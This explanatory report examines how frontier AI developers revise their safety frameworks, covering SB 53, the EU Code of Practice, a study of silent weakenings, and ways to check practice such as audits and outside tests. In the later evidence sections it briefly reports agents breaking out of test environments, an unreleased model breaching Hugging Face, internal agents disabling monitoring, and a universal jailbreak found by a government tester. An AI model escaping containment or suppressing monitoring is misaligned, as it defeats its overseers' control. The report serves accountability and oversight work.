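# Revised Safety Frameworks and Changed Practice: How to Tell Whether a Frontier AI Developer Has Become Less Safe

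## Safety frameworks and the difference between their text and a developer's practice

A safety framework is a published policy in which an AI developer states how it will assess and limit catastrophic risk from its most capable models. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's the Frontier Safety Framework. Some developers revise theirs several times a year, and each revision raises the question of whether the developer has become less careful or has only changed the wording.

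*California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than a billion dollars in property damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as theft or murder with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

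### What a framework contains

Most frameworks rest on a conditional promise that if a model can do some dangerous thing, the developer will have certain protections in place before going further. One example is OpenAI's treatment of biological and chemical weapons, in the version quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stated safeguards. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk, such as a misuse filter, an access limit or protection against theft of the model. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it can give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, beyond the help available from 2021 tools. If OpenAI's tests show that a model has reached this threshold, the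 company does not release it until the safeguards have sufficiently reduced the danger. A model reaches the higher "Critical" threshold if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the engineering of one through connected tools without human intervention. At that level the safeguards must already work while the model is in development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

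Other developers' frameworks have a similar structure but lack some elements. In December 2025 METR checked twelve frameworks for nine elements. All twelve included safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven covered protecting a model's weights, the numerical parameters that a thief would need to run it. Nine set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven stated an intention to test in a way that would not underestimate what the model can do, a worrying omission because every later step depends on the test result. The count shows whether a framework includes each element, but not how strict the element is.

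How much a framework demands depends on its individual commitments. In *Silent Revision*, a study of how developers rewrite their frameworks, Zhu (2026) counts as a commitment any statement in which a developer commits itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". OpenAI's "we do not deploy" is a strong commitment, while xAI's framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. They say low scores may be natural in such a young field, but they also found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them.

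### From the first policies to today's twelve

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that September. OpenAI followed in December with a beta version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024. That same month, sixteen organisations agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Most of them did not yet have a framework, and each promised to publish one before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

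The Seoul text also specified what the frameworks should contain. Signatories would set thresholds at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and explain how they would stay within them. If no mitigation could keep a risk below its threshold, they would not develop or deploy the model. The signatories expected their approaches to change and promised to explain any changes publicly, with reasons, although nobody could enforce that promise.

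By September 2024 only four companies had a framework, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024); the newest was Magic, which builds coding models. The summit deadline led more companies to publish one, and the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve, more than half of them announced in 2025. METR's twelve are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia, and Zhu still worked with twelve developers in 2026. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list, named six signatories that had published no framework by the end of 2025, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices instead, and Samsung had published a framework for AI on its devices.

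Many developers have revised their safety frameworks since first publishing them. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy, five of them from February 2026 or later. Zhu found at least two labelled versions for seven of the twelve developers, including five for xAI and four for Google DeepMind.

### What the law asks of a revision

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes most risk management in the industry as voluntary, with a few jurisdictions beginning to require some practices by law. California and the European Union have written rules about what a developer must do when it changes its framework.

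California's statute, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review. Its framework requirements apply to large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Such a company must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, and review it at least once a year. If the company materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute also forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. A developer that violates its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can bring the case.

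Two uncertainties weaken this. Zhu points out that SB 53 does not define "material modification", and Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would violate a developer's own framework.

The European rules are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can choose to sign. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, signatories can demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act by adhering to the Code. Every update to a signatory's framework must come with a version number, a date and a changelog that describes how and why the text has changed. The signatory must give the AI Office, the Commission's body for AI oversight, unredacted access to the update within five business days of confirming it. The public may see less, because under the Code's tenth commitment (reproduced in the Future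 of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*) signatories publish summarised versions of their frameworks "as necessary".

Both sets of rules allow a developer to change its framework. A developer in California may lower one of its own requirements if it publishes the change and gives a reason, but it may not ignore a requirement that is still in the framework. The European Code goes further by requiring the framework to be at least state of the art. It also requires an assessment, at least every twelve months, of the framework's "adequacy" (whether its measures suit the risks from the developer's models) and the developer's "adherence" (whether it has followed the framework). The assessment must include any instances of non-adherence and the reasons for them.

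### Why the text and the work come apart

A critic who says that a developer "has weakened its safety policy" may mean that the document now requires less, or that the company now runs fewer tests, uses looser safeguards, releases models sooner or publishes less detailed reports. Anyone can check the claim about the document by comparing its two versions, but the claim about the company's practice needs evidence from outside the document. A change in the text is weak evidence of a change in practice, and vice versa. Zhu's finding that 75% of traced changes weakened or removed a commitment is about documents, and it would hold even if no company had changed its testing. Stelling and colleagues list the same limitation for their own scores, noting that documented commitments may not reflect actual practice.

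Some evidence suggests that AI developers' practice diverges from their written commitments. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* update cites a study that found AI companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking AI-generated content and worst on securing model weights. Those commitments predate most of the frameworks, so the study does not establish how companies treat their current frameworks.

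Sociologists use the term "decoupling" for a loose connection between an organisation's formal structures and its daily work. Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their formal structures because society regards them as proper, and that doing so brings legitimacy, resources and better odds of survival. These structures do not necessarily help with the work and may hinder it, so organisations loosen the connection between the two. Meyer and Rowan wrote that such organisations rely on "a logic of confidence and good faith" instead of inspection and evaluation. Nils Brunsson gave a related account in 1989, and Zhu applies both to safety frameworks.

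The theory fits the history of the frameworks fairly well. A company with a summit deadline and governments watching has good reason to publish a framework regardless of the state of its testing. But companies that already did the work and needed a deadline to write it down would also have rushed to publish in 2025, so the timing alone cannot show that any particular framework is for display.

A gap can arise without decoupling. Zhu also draws on Diane Vaughan's study of the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which traced the failure to specialisation. When each part of an organisation sees only its own work, nobody sees how far the whole organisation has strayed. A policy team can sincerely believe that tests happen every three months while the evaluation team, short of staff, is running them every five. Conversely, a developer may write a modest rule and routinely do more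 than it requires, particularly where breaking the rule carries a fine.

### The margin between practice and requirement

The distance between what a developer does and what its text requires is the margin:

margin = practice − requirement

Both quantities need the same unit, on a scale where a higher number means more protection. A positive margin means the developer does more than it must, and a negative one means it is in breach.

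Two invented developers, Alder and Birch, both have a rule that they will test their models for dangerous capabilities at least every three months, or four times a year. Alder in fact tests every two months, or six times a year. Birch tests every five months, or an average of 2.4 times a year. Both then revise the rule to "at least every six months", or twice a year.

| | Rounds of tests a year | Margin under the 3-month rule | Margin under the 6-month rule |
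|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, testing every 2 months | 6 | +2 | +4 |
| Birch, testing every 5 months | 2.4 | −1.6 | +0.4 |
| Alder a year later, if it slows to every 5 months | 2.4 | −1.6 | +0.4 |

The two developers made an identical edit, and neither changed its behaviour on the day it took effect. The edit had no immediate consequence for Alder, but it ended Birch's breach without a single additional test. The last row shows that Alder, which runs six rounds a year, can now drop to two and still comply, whereas the old rule required at least four. We cannot tell from the text whether Alder will do so.

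A developer can widen its margin just by lowering its requirement, because the change in the margin equals the change in practice minus the change in the requirement. Alder's and Birch's margins both grew by two rounds a year, but neither developer became safer. A stricter requirement can likewise shrink the margin without any decline in practice. If Alder had promised monthly tests but kept testing every two months, its margin would have fallen from +2 to −6.

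Few real commitments are as easy to measure as a testing interval. When a developer promises "robust" safeguards, the most an outsider can usually judge is whether practice is above or below the requirement, not by how much. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use wording such as "may consider" for significant actions such as pausing development. A developer that says only that it "may" pause has not required itself to do anything, so no conduct can fall short and the margin can never be negative. Even a numerical commitment covers only what it counts, and six shallow rounds of tests may reveal less than two thorough ones.

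### Nine combinations of text and practice

Text and practice can each become weaker, stay the same or become stronger, which gives nine combinations.

| | Practice weaker | Practice the same | Practice stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Text weaker** | The developer promises less and does less. | The developer promises less and carries on as before. It may have been in breach of the old rule, or it may now do far more than the new one requires. | The developer does more but binds itself to less, for example because it has found a better method and wants room to change it again. |
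| **Text the same** | The developer does less under an unchanged promise. Readers of the framework see nothing, and the developer may be in breach. | Nothing has changed. | The developer does more than before of its own accord, and can stop without revising anything. |
| **Text stronger** | The developer promises more and does less. Anyone who reads only the framework gets the direction wrong. | Either the developer has written down work that it already did, or it has added a rule and not carried it out. | The developer promises more and does more, though perhaps not as much as it now promises. |

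The middle column is the hardest to interpret because two of its cells each cover two very different cases. Alder and Birch both belong under "text weaker, practice the same". Birch's edit is close to a recording revision, which moves the text to match what the developer already does. Alder's edit moves the text away from what the developer does and leaves slack. The cell below, where the text gets stronger and practice stays the same, covers both upward recording revisions and unimplemented tightenings, which are stricter rules that the developer does not carry out. The sign of the margin helps distinguish these two, because practice still meets the requirement after an upward recording revision but falls short after an unimplemented tightening.

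The choice of dates can also move a case from one cell to another. Suppose Birch did test every three months when its old rule took effect, was testing only every five months a year later, and then relaxed the rule to six. Its practice is the same in the month after the revision as in the month before, but weaker than when the old rule took effect. The longer comparison is the right one for judging whether a developer has become less safe. Otherwise any company could get the milder description by letting its practice weaken before it revised the text.

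The table works for one commitment at a time, and a whole revision usually doesn't fit in one cell. Zhu counted 61 commitments in tracing a single update of Anthropic's policy, and a developer can relax its testing schedule in the same document that tightens its protection against theft.

It also compares a developer only with its own past. If Alder tests every two months both this year and next, its practice has stayed the same, but next year's model may be much more dangerous, and six rounds of testing may be too few. A developer can keep every promise and not change its practice while the risk from its models grows, which is why the European Code requires an assessment of adequacy as well as adherence.

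## Establishing what changed in the text

Alder and Birch, the two invented developers, each changed a single number, which any reader could spot. A real revision may alter dozens of commitments, move some to another document and renumber the rest, while the developer announces only a few of the changes. Before asking what a developer does, an outsider needs a list of the commitments that changed and whether each became stricter or weaker.

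Zhu developed a procedure for identifying what changed between two versions of a framework and applied it to twelve revisions by seven developers. Anyone can follow it with the documents and a spreadsheet. The steps are to get both versions, trace every commitment from the old one to the new, search the developer's other documents for any commitments missing from the new one, and compare the result with the developer's own description of the revision.

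### Getting both versions

The current version of a framework is usually on the developer's website, but earlier ones may not be. Anthropic (2026) keeps a page that lists its policy's versions, several with a redline (a marked-up copy showing every edit). If a developer has no such page, the Internet Archive often has a copy, and fourteen of the files in Zhu's collection came from there. Zhu used framework pages, announcements and the Archive's records to establish which versions existed, and never assumed that a gap in the numbering meant a missing version.

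A version number alone does not identify a text, because developers sometimes replace a file without changing its version number. Zhu found nine of these re-uploads. Most were harmless, such as a corrected surname or a repaired hyperlink. But by late March 2025 Meta had replaced version 1.1 of its framework with a text that had the same number and differed in two material ways. Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the statement of which models the framework covers, so the framework no longer covered a model that equalled the frontier without exceeding it. It had also replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario" as the trigger for withholding a model. The remedy is to save a dated copy and record its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents that changes if the file does.

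### Tracing each commitment

For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu looked for the passage in the later version that covered the same subject, wherever it appeared. Zhu then searched the later version for commitments that had no counterpart in the earlier one, and classified every commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, relocated or added. A plain description of practice ("we test") counted as a full-strength commitment.

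A change is material if it alters at least one of six things:

- the commitment's scope
- its threshold or trigger
- who has to act
- how strong the obligation is
- how much the developer discloses
- what follows from a given result

Rewording a commitment at the same strength does not count as a change. The strongest terms are "must" and "will", followed by "intend to" and "aim to", then "may" and "consider", and finally "recommend". In its 2023 framework, for example, OpenAI promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its releases. The 2025 version has only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, so Zhu coded the commitment as weakened.

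Some of the coding rules affect the totals. Zhu counted a commitment as weakened when it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another. Leaving out these mixed cases lowers the overall share of weakenings from 75% to 70%. Zhu also treated items listed after "including" as part of the commitment, so that dropping one is a material change, but treated items listed after "for example" as illustrations only.

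### When a commitment moves to another document

A commitment that no longer appears in a framework may survive in another document. Zhu checked nine companion documents for this and found eight cases. In six of the eight, the developer did not clearly identify the move in its account of the revision.

One of the eight relocations shows why the search matters. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it took out a plan for security audits that included sampling-based checks of its controls and periodic testing by renowned outside experts. Anthropic's separate compliance document states that security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". Someone who compared only the two versions of the policy would conclude that Anthropic had dropped independent review, and Zhu at first coded the commitment as removed. The new passage still leaves out much of the original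 detail. Zhu groups relocations with weakenings and removals, but the overall share is 75% with or without the eight relocations.

The companion document also has to date from the same period as the revision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* came out in May 2026, thirteen months after version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, so Zhu did not use it to explain what OpenAI had dropped in April 2025. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" and that the new document explains how the company's practices align with the laws in California and Europe. Anyone tracing the next version of the Preparedness Framework will have to read both documents.

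### Comparing the changes with the developer's account

Stelling and colleagues point out that unless a developer publishes a changelog and the reasons for its changes, outsiders cannot easily distinguish legitimate adaptation from weakening. Anthropic publishes redlines for most of its revisions, OpenAI and Microsoft have published itemised changelogs, and Naver has described its changes in prose. xAI has published no account of any of its four revisions.

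For each material change, Zhu asked whether a person who read only the developer's account would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction. If so, the change is announced. If the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it, the change is partially announced. If the account doesn't mention it even at that level, the change is silent. The silent revision rate comes in two forms:

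strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research shows how the coding works. Version 2.0 of the framework described a model that "can or has been used to accelerate AI development", with progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". Version 3.0, from September 2025, describes a model that "has been used" in this way, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

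DeepMind made three edits in that sentence. Removing "can" means that a model that could double the pace of research no longer meets the definition if nobody has yet used it to do so. Removing "2x" leaves nothing in the definition to indicate how much acceleration is substantial. If progress tripled, DeepMind could hardly have denied that the old threshold applied, but the new wording leaves more room for argument. The effect of changing the baseline is less clear. If AI progressed more slowly before 2020, "historical rates" may be easier to exceed, which would make the threshold slightly stricter.

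Zhu coded the threshold as weakened because it had lost its number. The number was an illustration introduced by "e.g.", and the study counts dropping an illustration as material only if that alters the rule. Here it did, because the number was the only guide to what "substantially" meant. The loss of "can" would be material by itself. DeepMind wrote in its announcement that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Readers learn from this that definitions changed, but not that this one became vaguer, so the change is partially announced, which counts as silent under the strict rate but not the lenient one.

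Similarly, Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and its 2026 revision changed this to at least every twelve. The changelog describes the change as "adjusting the update cadence" and does not mention that the interval is longer.

### What Zhu found in twelve revisions

The full collection has 43 framework versions, counting re-uploads, from twelve developers. Zhu traced 710 commitment instances across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. Eight of those pairs came with an account of the revision. They contained 392 material changes, of which the developers fully announced 140, partially announced 134 and did not announce 118. The share of unannounced changes is therefore 64% if partial announcements count as unannounced (the strict rate) and 30% if they don't (the lenient rate).

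| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
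| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, 10 to 20 February 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no account | no account |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 17 | 10 | 7 | no account | no account |
| xAI, August to December 2025 | 1 | 3 | 5 | no account | no account |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | no account | no account |

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. (The rows above add up to 307, a discrepancy in the study that doesn't affect the share.) The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one developer is left out, so no single company produces the result. However, weakenings were outnumbered in DeepMind's version 3.1, Meta's version 2 and xAI's small revision of December 2025.

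The 75% excludes 173 additions. Including them, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes. This makes a particularly large difference for Meta's revision, which added 57 commitments and weakened 11. Neither percentage is definitive. Additions do not always increase protection, since a new "may" counts the same as a new "must", but a share that excludes them does not show whether a framework as a whole became weaker.

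Developers were less forthcoming about weakenings than about strengthenings. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The gap appears in seven of the eight revisions that had an account, though it is tiny in some. Anthropic's first revision showed the reverse. The gap is starkest in DeepMind's two revisions, whose accounts clearly identified none of the 23 weakenings, even though version 3.1 mostly tightened the text and DeepMind clearly identified eight of the ten strengthenings.

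On the lenient reading, however, the gap is only 33% against 30%. Developers mentioned the two kinds of change about equally often but were vaguer about weakenings. Zhu thinks this pattern fits decoupling, since an organisation that displays its framework to outsiders would describe what it adds and say less about what it loosens. Zhu does not infer intent, because the people who write changelogs may simply be proud of the new parts.

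Longer accounts were not necessarily more informative. Anthropic explained version 3.0 in more than 14,000 words but listed only three separate items and did not clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes. DeepMind covered version 3.1 in 358 words and six items, and had the lowest strict rate of the eight revisions. Across all eight, the rate fell as the number of items rose (a rank correlation of −0.58) and was less closely related to length (−0.24), although eight revisions are too few to be conclusive.

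A redline avoids the problem by showing every edit, but it doesn't indicate which edits matter. For version 3.1 of its policy, from April 2026, Anthropic described two clarifications, which it said did not "significantly change the substance of the policy", and some smaller edits for style and clarity. Zhu traced that update separately and found that 56 of 61 commitments were intact, four were weaker and one was new. The redline marked all five changes. Anthropic's written summaries did not clearly identify two of them, including a change to which internal models Anthropic must cover in its Risk Reports, its periodic assessments of the overall risk from its models. Anthropic and Zhu may disagree about what counts as substance, but readers can use the redline to judge for themselves.

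California's requirement to justify material changes has not visibly helped so far. The strict rate was 60% in the three revisions before the law took effect and 67% in the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to support any claim about cause. A company can justify a revision without listing what it changed, so Zhu proposes that the law require companies to list every material change and its direction.

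### How far to trust the counts

A Claude model, made by Anthropic, did the first round of coding under Zhu's written rules. Zhu then reviewed 244 of the 710 rows individually, and later every row where repeat runs had disagreed with the codes. Nobody else coded the documents by hand. The independent checks came from other runs and versions of Claude, so they show that different models apply the rules similarly, but not whether human experts would agree. Anthropic is also one of the companies in the study, which makes the heavy reliance on Claude a little awkward.

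On a sample of fifty commitments, two other Claude models agreed with Zhu much more about what had changed than about whether the developer had announced it. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. For whether a change was material, alpha was 0.94 for one model and 1.00 for the other, and for the change's outcome it was 0.92 for both. For announcement status it was only 0.59 and 0.60, below the 0.667 that Krippendorff sets as the minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of those disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partially announced.

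The lenient rate is also sensitive to how one reads a vague changelog. It fell from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined the disputed rows, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. Both rates depend on how finely one divides a document. When Zhu counted sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

The tally gives every commitment the same weight, so dropping a promise to pause training counts as much as holding a meeting less often. This may explain why readers disagree so sharply about the same revision. Zhu coded 30 weakenings and two strengthenings in OpenAI's version 2. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) advertised "stronger requirements" for reducing severe risks, and AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by an outside critic, called the new version "clearly better", though also "underspecified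 and totally inadequate". The critic liked its more sensible structure and its attention to misaligned models used inside the company. A count of commitments misses a better structure and records a new topic only as additions. The count is good for finding changes, but readers still have to judge how much each one matters.

### Why the 75% figure says nothing about practice

Zhu excluded system cards, the reports that developers release with a model to describe its tests and safeguards, because they record what a developer did at one point in time. The coding rules also exclude statements about past evaluations. The study therefore does not measure practice.

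Microsoft's move from six months to twelve is one of the 230. As with Alder and Birch, Zhu's spreadsheet would have the same entry whether Microsoft still holds the discussion every six months or was already holding it only once a year.

Comparing texts also misses changes in practice that come without a revision, and OpenAI's conduct in the second half of 2026 is a likely example. In August, after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to the Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. On 1 September, OpenAI was still applying the April 2025 framework when it classed its Astra model as Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. Later that month, it wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it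 was working on a framework to codify its new training practices. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December.

OpenAI's practice changed a good deal over those months, if its own description is accurate. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes training systems cut off from the live internet, monitoring of every internal deployment that uses tools, and a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. It also mentions pauses in training and the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. Comparing versions of the Preparedness Framework would not have revealed these changes, because no new version appeared in that period.

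## Gathering evidence of what the developer does

Most of what the public knows about OpenAI's change of practice in late 2026 comes from OpenAI. Its account may be accurate, but the company chose what to include. The developer has less control over other kinds of evidence, but these tend to arrive later and cover less. The table lists the main kinds, starting with those the developer controls most.

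| Evidence | What it can show | Who controls it | When it arrives | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System cards and Risk Reports | Which tests the developer ran and which safeguards it says it operates | The developer | With a release, or periodically | The developer picks the contents, and readers rarely learn the test conditions |
| Admissions of non-compliance | Where practice fell short of the text | The developer | Often weeks or months after the lapse | Candid companies look worse than companies that keep quiet |
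| Outside tests | What a model can do and whether its safeguards resist attack | The developer grants access, and the tester runs the tests | Around a release | The tested version may differ from the released one |
| Compliance reviews and audits | Whether the company did what its framework requires | Usually the developer hires the reviewer and agrees the scope | Once a year, if at all | A narrow scope can produce a clean result, and findings go out of date |
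| Investigations after incidents | How models and controls behaved in a real failure | The developer supplies the data and negotiates the scope | About six weeks after the Hugging Face attack | One failure may not be typical |
| Staff disclosures | Decisions and shortcuts that the company did not publish | The employee, who may risk dismissal | Unpredictably, often after the person leaves | One person sees only part of the company and may have a grievance |
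| Regulators' requests and incident reports | Internal records that the company must hand over | The regulator, although the company keeps the records | Within days for some incidents, months for an inquiry | Much stays confidential, and a lawsuit gives one side's case |

An outsider can add this evidence to the spreadsheet of changed commitments, noting for each commitment what evidence exists, who produced it and when the developer did the work. The developer may have done the work months before anyone published an account of it, so using the publication date can make a change in practice seem to come after a revision when it came before.

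### What developers publish about themselves

System cards are the easiest evidence to get. They can show work that the framework never required and work that is missing. If Birch, the invented developer that promised tests every three months, dated the tests in its system cards, readers could spot the five-month gaps without inside information. Anthropic's Risk Reports can also cover models that the company uses only internally.

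In both cases the developer decides what to include. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, write that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or reveals whether the company softened or withheld bad results. Specific statements therefore deserve more weight than general ones, such as a statement that the company takes testing seriously, which could hardly be false. A statement that the company tested a model on 3 May could be false, and California forbids materially false statements about compliance.

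Admissions of non-compliance are more credible than most of what a company publishes about itself, because it rarely gains by inventing a lapse. Anthropic, for instance, admitted in 2024 that it had finished one set of evaluations three days late. But developers choose which lapses to admit, and admitting small ones does them little harm. Admissions can also come late. According to CNA's *California sues OpenAI over AI models' cyberattacks on Hugging Face, other companies*, OpenAI and other developers often took weeks or months to disclose that their agents had broken out of test environments, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found out.

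A developer's admissions can also show that a safeguard it lists is weaker than it sounds. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that it monitors every internal deployment that uses tools. A month earlier it had reported that agents inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI may have fixed the problem in between, but its statement that it monitors these deployments is weak evidence that the monitoring works.

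Counting admitted failures is a poor way to compare developers, because a developer that looks hard for its own failures and publishes them will have a longer list than one that never looks for them.

### Outside tests of models and safeguards

Developers often let outside organisations test a model before release. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these tests as a way to confirm or add evidence for the company's safety claims and to guard against blind spots. The outside organisation runs the test, so the developer has less influence over the result than over its own system card. But the developer still decides which version of the model the organisation gets and for how long.

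In April 2026, for example, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 after six hours of expert work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). A universal jailbreak is a method that works against a model's safeguards generally, in this case those meant to block dangerous help with hacking. OpenAI replied that it had addressed the weakness, and that other outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked all verified high-severity attacks of this kind. But the Institute could not properly test the final version. Its finding is good evidence about the safeguards on the version it attacked, but the public had only OpenAI's account of the safeguards on the version people could use.

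Testers sometimes examine a version of a model that nobody will release. OpenAI (2026) explained in August that some outside cyber tests use lowered safeguards to measure the model's underlying ability. A frightening result from such a test is weak evidence of what an ordinary customer could make the model do.

Even a test of the right version may not predict how the model behaves in other situations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test about situations it doesn't cover. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the results become less accurate as testing moves from a single model to many agents working together.

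Another drawback of using outside tests to judge a revised framework is that they examine the model, not the company. A tester who breaks a safeguard in six hours has evidence against a promise of "robust" protection, but doesn't learn whether the developer ran its own tests on time or who approved the release.

### Compliance reviews

A compliance review examines whether a developer has followed its own framework. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, set out how an independent party could conduct one. They point out that board members, senior managers and employees on other projects may not know whether the developer is following its framework, just as the public doesn't. By May 2025, when they wrote the paper, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning such reviews.

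Anyone designing a review has to decide who conducts it, what information the reviewer sees, how the reviewer assesses compliance, what becomes public, whether a bad result delays anything, and when reviews take place. Homewood and colleagues suggest a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive answer to each of these six questions.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
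| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an AI evaluation firm | A Big Four firm and experts in the relevant fields |
| Information | Structural | Structural and procedural, with staff interviews | Structural, procedural, operational and technical |
| Method | Use the framework as written | Check a short list of controls | Check a full list of controls |
| Disclosure | The company acknowledges that a review happened | The public gets the overall result, and key stakeholders get a summary | The public gets the summary, and key stakeholders get the details |
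| Effect on the company's plans | No delay | Some actions wait until the company complies in a few key areas | Some actions wait until the company complies in key areas |
| Timing | Ad hoc | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Structural information, such as organisation charts and published policies, describes how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural information, such as internal reports and system documentation, covers how it carries out those intentions. Operational information comes from staff interviews and outside inquiries about how the procedures work in daily use. Technical information comes from the models and infrastructure themselves, including monitoring systems and code.

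These differences would determine whether a review found Birch's five-month gaps between tests. A minimalist reviewer would read the framework and the organisation chart, and would learn that Birch promises tests every three months and has a team to run them. To find the gaps, the reviewer would need the internal test reports or a conversation with the evaluation team. Even if a minimalist reviewer found them, Birch would have to disclose only that a review had taken place.

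The findings also depend on the review method. A control framework turns each commitment into one or more controls, which are specific items a reviewer can check. Birch's three-month rule might become a log of test dates, a warning when a test is nearly due and a named manager who must explain any delay. A reviewer could instead rate how mature the company's testing process is. Using the safety framework as written takes less work, but the reviewer must then decide what a phrase such as "robust safeguards" requires.

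Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve compliance as well as measure it. They cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and evidence that staff may tell reviewers about problems they had kept from senior managers. But expecting a review could also distort its findings, because staff who know that the reviewer comes every January may comply better then than in August.

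A company has good reason to hesitate over a review, since reviewers could leak trade secrets or learn where its security is weak. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe how an Amazon Web Services insider noticed a misconfiguration during a cloud security compliance review and later used it to reach Capital One's banking data. Companies can reduce these risks by vetting reviewers, logging which files they open and showing sensitive documents only in a controlled room. Reviews also cost money and take up managers' time, and employees may censor themselves in interviews.

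A clean review shows only that the developer met its own rules, however weak they are. Birch would fail a review under its old rule and pass one under its new rule without running any more tests, and a reader comparing the two verdicts could wrongly conclude that it had improved. Reviewers can prevent this mistake by reporting what the developer did, with dates and numbers, alongside the verdict.

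### Audits and levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose auditing that goes further. Auditors would verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and would also judge its systems and practices against its own policies, applicable regulations and industry best practice. They could therefore fault a company for a weak rule even if it had followed that rule perfectly. Audits would cover misuse, unintended model behaviour, information security and wider social harms such as addiction to AI, and would include models that the company uses only internally.

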